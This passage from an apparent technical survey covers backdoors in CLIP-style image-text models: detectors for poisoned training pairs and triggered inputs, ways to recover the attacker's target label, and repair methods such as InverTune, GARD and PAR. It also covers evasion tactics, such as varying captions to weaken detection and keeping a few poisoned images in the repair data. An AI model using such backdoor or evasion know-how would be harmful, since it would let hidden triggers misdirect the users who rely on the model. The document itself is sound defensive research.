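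The detector scores each pair, and the defender has to infer the target from the captions of the high-scoring pairs. Even with an excellent AUROC, most of the flagged pairs can be clean. The patch attack poisons 0.01% of the 2.3 million pairs, or about 230. A threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 0.28% of the clean pairs, or about 6,400, so only one flagged caption in 30 would contain the target, "banana". The defender would have to look for words that are much more common in the flagged captions than in the whole dataset.

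### An unintended backdoor in a public dataset

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on CC3M without poisoning it and inspected the highest-scoring images by hand. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Others were near-identical pictures that shared one caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset. Nobody seems to have planted them, but they resemble a poisoning attack because one visual pattern occurs hundreds of times with the same text.

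To test whether models had learned this as a backdoor, they used the caption as the target and inverted a trigger for it with an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. They added the caption to the ImageNet labels as an extra class, according to Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, which reproduces the documentation for their code. The inverted trigger made their own CC3M model classify 92.4% of ImageNet images as the caption. In a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, a trigger found the same way worked on 98.9%. That model was trained on CC12M, a larger set of captioned web images.

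Here the defender learns the target before the trigger, and gets the exact wording of a target that would be hard to find otherwise. ImageNet has no birthday cake class, so InverTune could at best have returned something like "candle".

It is less certain that this is a backdoor in the usual sense. As a check, Huang and colleagues inverted triggers for "a photo of great white shark" with the same settings, and these worked on only 45% and 13% of images. But the shark searches started from random colours, while the cake search started from a picture of the cake, so it may have found a natural trigger, like Neural Cleanse's airplane pattern. Starting a shark search from a picture of a shark would have made the comparison fairer.

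### Using the captions to find the pairs

Two newer detectors use captions in their search, which brings them closer to identifying the target. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) proposes CASCADE, which needs the training data and ordinary pre-trained encoders, so the defender does not have to train a model on the suspect data. CASCADE estimates from each image what text embedding a suitable caption would have, and selects the 100 pairs whose real captions match that estimate worst. It then looks for other captions that resemble those 100, on the assumption that poisoned captions cluster around the target. A defender could read the 100 captions to look for the target, although Chen and colleagues use them only to find more poisoned pairs.

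In Chen and colleagues' tests on CC3M, the average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.987 for CASCADE and 0.929 for DAO. The DAO average is probably too low. Chen and colleagues describe their models as ResNet-50, but their DAO figures for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG match, to four decimal places, those that Huang and colleagues published for ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, DAO scored at least 0.997 on all four attacks.

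An attacker can vary the captions to make them cluster less. With a trigger optimised to resemble the target, this lowered CASCADE's AUROC only from 0.958 for captions built from templates to 0.939 for independently written descriptions of the target. The drop was presumably small because all the descriptions were still about the same thing.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also searches for repeated phrases. Once it has a set of suspicious pairs, it looks for a phrase that appears in much of the set but is uncommon in the rest of the data. Such a phrase is a natural candidate for the target, though the method again outputs a list of pairs to remove. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

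Li and colleagues report far worse results for Huang and colleagues' detector, which found only 4.8% of the pairs poisoned with a patch. The two studies use different measures (AUROC describes the whole ranking, while recall depends on the defender's threshold), but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in the poisoning rate or the encoder may also have contributed. TraceGuard has trouble when poisoned pairs are rare. It missed those of *BadCLIP++* at all four rates tested below 5%, and Huang and colleagues' main tests used much lower rates, from 0.01% to 0.1%.

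All these detectors need the data that the attacker poisoned. If the attacker fine-tuned a clean model on private data, or changed the encoder without captions as BadEncoder does, the original training set contains no trace of the target. Detectors can also flag clean data. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets and 20% from a mixture of them, so a phrase that recurs among flagged captions is only a candidate target. A sensible next step is to invert a trigger for that phrase, as in the birthday cake case.

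### Triggered images that users submit

A defender without the training data may still be able to monitor what users submit. BDetCLIP, a detector by Niu, He and colleagues (2024), checks each incoming image for signs of a trigger. It needs only the embeddings the model returns, so it also works for a model behind an online interface. The paper, first titled *BDetCLIP*, was later retitled *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*.

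For each class, a language model writes two kinds of text. The first is a set of accurate descriptions, such as the colour, shape and fins of a goldfish. The second is the class name followed by an irrelevant sentence, for instance "A photo of a goldfish" and then a remark about sunlight on a city street. Let $d_y$ be the average embedding of the descriptions for class $y$, and $r_y$ the embedding of the text with the irrelevant sentence. The score of an image $x$ adds up the differences over all classes:

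$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{y}\Big[\cos\big(f(x),d_y\big)-\cos\big(f(x),r_y\big)\Big]$$

Changing the text has a strong effect for clean images and a weaker one for triggered images, so a low score is suspicious. Niu and colleagues suggest that this is because a trigger is a meaningless pattern of pixels, which training links to the target but not to a detailed description of anything.

On ImageNet, the average AUROC over four attacks was between 0.946 and 0.975, depending on the target. Checking 50,000 images took about three minutes, compared with more than ten hours for TeCo, an older method that distorts each image in many ways. The method's main weakness was the BadCLIP attack by Liang and colleagues, on which its AUROC was 0.694. That rose to 0.909 after fine-tuning with CleanCLIP, which left the trigger working on 90% of images. A modified version of the method reached 0.977 on the prompt-learning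 attack by Bai and colleagues, which DECREE and SEER cannot detect.

BDetCLIP flags suspicious images but does not identify the target. The defender can infer the target by labelling the flagged images with the suspect model and counting how often each label appears, much as InverTune does with perturbed images. Because the flagged images carry the attacker's own trigger, the defender does not risk optimising the wrong kind of perturbation. Subspace Detection could also supply suspicious samples to label and count in this way.

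How well the count works depends on how many triggered images arrive. Niu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the lowest score among some clean images. With 99 clean images, a new clean image from the same source has a 1% chance of scoring below that threshold. Suppose users submit 10,000 images, 20 of them triggered, and the detector catches half of the triggered ones. It would then flag 10 triggered images and about 100 clean ones. Ten images labelled "mushroom" would stand out if the other 100 had a wide range of labels. If only two of the 10,000 images were triggered, the detector would catch about one, which would not stand out.

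The defender should count labels using plain captions instead of the detailed descriptions. In one model with a clean-label backdoor aimed at "banana", the trigger worked on 97.4% of images with plain captions from a simple template as the class texts, but on only 0.4% with the averaged descriptions. A defender who used the descriptions would have seen correct labels and no sign of the target.

If the target is not on the class list, the defender can pass the flagged images to the methods that turn embeddings into text. The test for an exact caption should also be more reliable on these images because they contain the real trigger.

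Methods that rely on suspicious images don't help before the first attack. An attacker can leave the trigger unused for months, and any image flagged during that time is a false alarm. The absence of suspicious images therefore does not show that the model is clean. Once the attacker uses the trigger, a single image reveals the target label, but the defender can hardly tell the attack from an ordinary model error.

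### Disagreement with a trusted model

A defender can also compare the suspect model with one that does not share its backdoor. Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, use FastSAM, a model that outlines objects in a picture when given their names. Their method, EftCLIP, works as follows:

1. Ask the suspect CLIP model for the objects that best match the image, typically the top five or seven.
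2. Give these names to FastSAM, and keep those it can locate with enough confidence.
3. Cut out the located regions and have CLIP label each one separately.
4. Take the names from step 1 that appear in neither step 2 nor step 3.

In one triggered street scene, CLIP listed "umbrella", "bicycle", "human", "car" and "road". FastSAM found everything except the umbrella, which was the attacker's target.

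The method therefore outputs the target label directly, although Hossain and colleagues call it a "trigger". Their "affected labels" name the objects that are really in the triggered images, such as the bicycle, not the attacker's target. They use these labels to choose images for repairing the model.

The method detected the trigger in 87% to 90% of images, in tests on 500 and 1,000 images from each of two datasets. All of those images carried the trigger, so the tests don't measure how often the method would name a label on a clean image. It probably would sometimes, because in another of the examples FastSAM's list lacked "field" as well as "umbrella", though a field may well have been in the picture. Counting labels over many images should help, since "umbrella" was on CLIP's list in all five examples and "field" in only one.

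EftCLIP assumes that the target is a kind of object that FastSAM can locate, and that it is not in the picture. It would not suit a target such as "enthusiastic", which no segmentation model can outline. The candidate names must also include the target. Hossain and colleagues focus on visible triggers and leave detecting invisible ones to future work.

Like BDetCLIP, the method needs images with the real trigger. On clean images, the backdoor does not make CLIP list "umbrella", so the two models' outputs don't differ in a way that reveals the target. A universal perturbation could replace the trigger, but FastSAM would then add little, because the defender already knows that most labels of perturbed images are wrong.

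For a model derived from OpenAI's CLIP, the original public model may be a better reference than a segmentation model. The defender would label every incoming image with both models and count the labels that only the suspect model gives. This would also work for targets that are not objects. Fine-tuning changes some labels in a clean model too, but those changes should be spread over many classes, while a trigger makes the model match images of unrelated things to the same text.

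## What a correct label is worth in repairing the model

A defender who has found the target label usually wants to remove the backdoor and keep the model. Knowing the label, the defender can build a trigger that makes the model predict that label, add the trigger to clean images, and train the model to ignore it. InverTune identifies the label and then repairs the model this way. Other methods repair the model without knowing the target, and in recent tests one of them did better than InverTune.

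### Building a trigger for the label

InverTune's trigger has the same form as Neural Cleanse's, with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that turn an image $x$ into a stamped image $\tilde x$. Sun and colleagues find both by minimising a weighted sum of four losses:

$$5\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}$$

- $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$ is small when the stamped image matches the target text better than the texts for other classes.
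- $\mathcal L_{\text{emb}}$ is the distance between the embeddings of the stamped and original images.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$ is 1 minus SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}$ is the L1 norm of the mask, which keeps the trigger small.

Only the first loss uses the label. Without it, the recovered triggers worked on less than 1% of images for all six attacks.

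Removing one of the other three losses often made the trigger less effective, which is surprising because these losses restrict the trigger. Without the visual similarity loss, the trigger's success rate on the Blended model fell from 90.2% to 13.8%. Without the embedding loss, it fell from 89.7% to 46.9% on the BadCLIP model. Perhaps these losses steer the search away from poor solutions.

For the three attacks with a patch in the corner, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner. For the others, it was an irregular pattern that looked little like the original.

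### Tuning the neurons that respond

InverTune then uses the trigger to find and adjust the part of the image encoder that reacts to it:

1. Run a batch of 64 clean images through the encoder, with and without the trigger, and record the average activations in each layer.
2. Divide the size of each layer's change by the size of its clean activations. Keep the layers whose result is more than one standard deviation above the mean.
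3. Within those layers, use k-means clustering to split the neurons into two groups by how much they change, and keep the group that changes more.
4. Adjust only these neurons for 200 steps, so that they respond to a stamped image as they do to the original.

A second loss in the last step keeps the similarity between clean images and their texts close to its old value. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the BadCLIP attack's success rate (ASR) fell to 0.004%, but the model's clean accuracy (CA) also fell, to 0.12%. When they doubled the weight of this loss, the ASR after repair was 5.9%.

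The affected layers are easy to pick out in the ResNet-50 encoder, where the relative change was 1.38 in the last of the four stages and at most 0.18 in the others. They are harder to pick out in the ViT-B/32 encoder, where the two most affected blocks had relative changes of 0.38 and 0.36, not far above the threshold of 0.33.

On the ResNet-50 model with a BadCLIP backdoor, the repair lowered ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% and CA from 58.32% to 55.25%. Across all six attacks, the highest remaining ASR was 1.02%. When Wang and colleagues ran InverTune on their own BadCLIP models, the remaining ASR was higher, at 6.06% on ResNet-50 and 4.70% on ViT-B/32.

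A correct label does not guarantee a good repair. Sun and colleagues also tuned the BadCLIP model with adversarial examples instead of the inverted trigger. They aimed these examples at "mushroom", the correct label, but the tuned model still had an ASR of 33.42%.

CLIP-Inspector's repair is simpler. Jindal and colleagues apply the trigger recovered for the highest-scoring class to clean images, keep the images' true labels, and fine-tune the prompt-learning network on them. The average ASR fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, and accuracy barely changed. For WaNet, the average ASR over ten datasets was 5.3% after repair, although CLIP-Inspector had flagged a clean label in one of the ten models. If the average includes that model, its ASR after repair was at most 53%, so the wrong label did not make the repair useless.

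### Repairing with the wrong label

To see how much the label matters, Sun and colleagues repaired the same BadCLIP model with five different labels. Its true target was "mushroom".

| Label used for the repair | Rank in the identification step | ASR afterwards | CA afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 1 | 0.49% | 55.25% |
| agaric | 2 | 0.97% | 55.70% |
| maillot | 3 | 49.38% | 55.99% |
| cardigan | 5 | 57.56% | 56.19% |
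| bee | chosen at random | 78.88% | 56.48% |

The near miss worked almost as well as the correct label. "Agaric" and "mushroom" have similar text embeddings, so a trigger that moves images towards one probably activates the backdoor for the other too. A defender planning this kind of repair may therefore not need the attacker's exact word.

The results seem to show a sharp break after "agaric", whereas Sun and colleagues conclude that lower-ranked labels still help, but less and less. Ranks below second meant very little in this model, because "maillot" (a swimsuit) and "cardigan" did not measurably rise under the perturbation. A swimsuit is also not obviously closer in meaning to a mushroom than a bee is. The differences between these three labels could reflect chance or the particular triggers that the search found.

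All three unrelated labels reduced the ASR somewhat, but on this model they were no more useful than having no label. Tuning with the universal perturbation, which needs no label, left an ASR of 54.33%, about the same as tuning with "maillot" or "cardigan".

Clean accuracy rose slightly as the labels got worse, so a defender who compared the repaired models by accuracy alone would choose the one repaired with "bee".

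This evidence comes from one backdoored model with one target. Wang and colleagues' test with "banana" and "screen" confirms on a second model that an unrelated label can ruin the repair, but nobody has repeated the near-miss result. "Agaric" is also about as close to "mushroom" as another label can be, so that result does not show whether "artichoke" or "forest floor" would be close enough. A near miss might also work less well if the attacker had used one fixed slogan instead of 131 captions, since the backdoor would then affect fewer related phrases.

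### Repairing without a target

GARD avoids the risk of a wrong label by never choosing one. Instead, it trains the model to resist the text-free perturbations that Wang and colleagues used to study backdoors. For each batch of clean images, it does the following:

1. Optimise a faint change to the whole of each image, altering no colour value by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, to move the embedding as far as possible.
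2. Make a second copy of each image, and optimise a 32-by-32-pixel patch in its centre for the same purpose.
3. Update the model so that the embeddings of both copies move back towards that of the clean image, while clean images still match their captions.

With $x'$ for a perturbed copy, the loss that moves its embedding back is

$$1-\cos\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

The update treats the clean embedding $f(x)$ as fixed and pulls only the perturbed embedding towards it. GARD repeats the searches as the model changes, which lets it find weaknesses that the earlier perturbations missed.

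Wang and colleagues tested GARD on six attacks with two image encoders. Repair reduced the ASR to 0.88% or lower in all 12 cases. InverTune got it below 1% in only two of them. Its repair of BadVision failed on ViT-B/32 and left an ASR of 33.45% on ResNet-50.

GARD needs both kinds of perturbation. Without the patches, the attack success rate for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32 was 99.84%, almost as high as before the repair. Without the whole-image changes, the rate for BadVision was 36.63%.

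GARD's effect on clean accuracy depends on the encoder. It lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points on ViT-B/32, but by 5.6 to 6.2 points on ResNet-50 for BadNets, Blended and SIG. In image-to-text retrieval, the attack success rate was slightly above 1% for two of the six attacks.

A trigger can also keep some of its effect when the ASR is low. After the repair, the embeddings of images with the BadVision trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with those of their clean originals, up from 0.55. The trigger still moved the embeddings, though rarely far enough to produce the target label. For BadCLIP, the similarity rose from 0.31 to 0.99, so almost no effect remained.

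### Poisoned images in the repair data

GARD works poorly if the repair data contains the attacker's images. Wang and colleagues added a few images with the BadCLIP trigger and the target label to the 20,000 clean ones.

| Poisoned images added | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| none | 0.8% |
| 1 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 68.7% |
| 5 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 98.8% |

Because the model already has the backdoor, a few poisoned examples may be enough to maintain it, even though the rest of the training tends to remove it. Clean accuracy again doesn't reveal the backdoor, since it stayed between 60% and 61% throughout. The risk is low for a defender who uses a trusted copy of ImageNet, but higher for one who collects images from the web.

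Knowing the target could help with the repair. Wang and colleagues also ran GARD on clean data without any images of the target class, and the ASR was only 0.03%. A defender who knew the label could therefore delete every image with that label or a similar one before the repair, which would remove the poisoned images too. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and nobody has tested the combination.

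### PAR and CBPT

*Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) proposes a repair called PAR that uses neither a target nor a trigger. PAR fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs with CLIP's usual loss, which keeps images and captions matched, plus a term that pushes all embeddings away from those of the backdoored model. The push stops when the average squared distance between old and new embeddings passes 2.15, at which point they are roughly at right angles (a cosine of about −0.08).

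How well PAR works depends on the trigger. On ResNet-50, the ASR after repair was 0.0% for Blended, 6.3% for BadNets and 30.4% for BadCLIP, with a clean accuracy of about 53%. When Singh and colleagues replaced the random noise in the BadNets patch with coloured stripes, the ASR after repair rose to 42.4%.

PAR is less sensitive to contaminated data than GARD appears to be. With 50 poisoned images among 250,000, it reduced the ASR of a striped Blended trigger from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when the data was clean. The poisoned share was similar to that in GARD's test with five poisoned images, but the attacks and encoders differed, so the comparison is rough. PAR also lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 59.6% to 54.3%, while InverTune lowered the accuracy of such a model by less than one point.

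Class-wise backdoor prompt tuning (CBPT), the method in *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025), guesses the attacker's target for each image by taking the wrong class whose text best matches the image. It then optimises a small change that moves the image towards a photograph of that class. Finally, it keeps both encoders fixed and trains four vectors that accompany each class name, so that the model no longer gives the changed image the guessed label.

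The guess for a dog photograph might be "cat", so it will usually be wrong. Even so, the average ASR over seven attacks fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 59%. For BadCLIP, the ASR fell from 98.81% to 0.54%. Kong and colleagues use the photograph least similar to the original image. When they used the most similar one instead, the ASR for BadCLIP fell only to 24.71%. They attribute the method's success to the resemblance between adversarial and triggered images. Another possible reason is that the trained vectors move every class text away from the captions the attacker used.

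CBPT protects only the classes for which it has trained vectors. The image encoder still has the backdoor, so a user who types a new caption about the target would probably get the attacker's match. CBPT is therefore suitable for a company with a fixed list of labels, but not for someone who publishes a model for general use.

### Data and running time

Wang and colleagues timed four repair methods on the same type of graphics card. CleanCLIP, the oldest of them, fine-tunes the model on clean pairs and on heavily altered copies of the same images and captions.

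| Method | Uses the target label | Clean data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InverTune | yes | 50,000 images | 93 minutes |
| GARD | no | 20,000 labelled images | 43 minutes |
| PAR | no | 500,000 pairs | 148 minutes |
| CleanCLIP | no | 500,000 pairs | 215 minutes |
| CBPT | no | 16,000 labelled images | not tested |

Singh and colleagues used only 250,000 pairs for PAR in their own tests. They also found that computer-generated pairs can replace real ones. On ViT-B/32 with the striped patch, 250,000 generated pairs gave an ASR of 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for the same number of real pairs, but clean accuracy was about four points lower with the generated pairs.

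A correct label can make up for a shortage of data. When Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 ImageNet images, PAR and CleanCLIP left BadCLIP's ASR at 99.9%, while InverTune reduced it to 4.2%. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that their repair, which subtracts a correction from the model's weights, needs about a hundredth of the data that earlier clean-data repairs use. GARD needs no label, but it is less effective with few images. With 1,000 instead of 20,000, it left an ASR of 14.62% for BadCLIP and 87.59% for BadVision.

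Sun and colleagues report about two hours for InverTune, also on an RTX 4090, compared with Wang and colleagues' 93 minutes. Their results differ much more for the steps after identification, inversion and tuning, which took about 70 minutes in Sun and colleagues' tests and under 13 in Wang and colleagues'. A defender who already has the label from another source, such as the captions of poisoned training pairs, needs only these steps. InverTune would finish the repair in less than a third of the time GARD takes if they take under 13 minutes, but would be slower than GARD if they take about 70.

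### Other uses of the label

Even a defender who repairs the model with GARD may want to know the target. Most of the uses below are inferences from how backdoors work, and the repair studies do not test them.

The label can indicate what the attacker wanted. A target such as "suitable for all ages" would suggest that the attacker was trying to get pictures past a content filter, and the defender could check which systems use the model to filter content. "Banana" would reveal much less, since it might be a test or an arbitrary choice.

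A repaired copy does not help people who have already downloaded the backdoored model. If the publisher names the target, these users know which of the model's answers to distrust and can search their records for images that the model matched to the target text. Some of those images may contain the real trigger, which would let the defender measure the ASR directly instead of estimating it with a substitute trigger.

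The label also gives the defender a target to test after a repair. In Sun and colleagues' BadCLIP model, the universal perturbation that had sent nearly all images to "mushroom" no longer worked after the repair. But they had optimised it for the old model, so its failure is fairly weak evidence that the repair worked. A better test would be to invert a new trigger for "mushroom" on the repaired model and compare its success rate with those of triggers inverted for unrelated labels.

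This test is reliable only if the label is correct. If InverTune had identified "screen" in a model whose target was "banana", a new search for a "screen" trigger might fail and make the repair look successful, even though the attacker's trigger still worked. The defender should therefore also repeat the label-free search, with both a patch and a whole-image change, and check whether a different label now ranks first.
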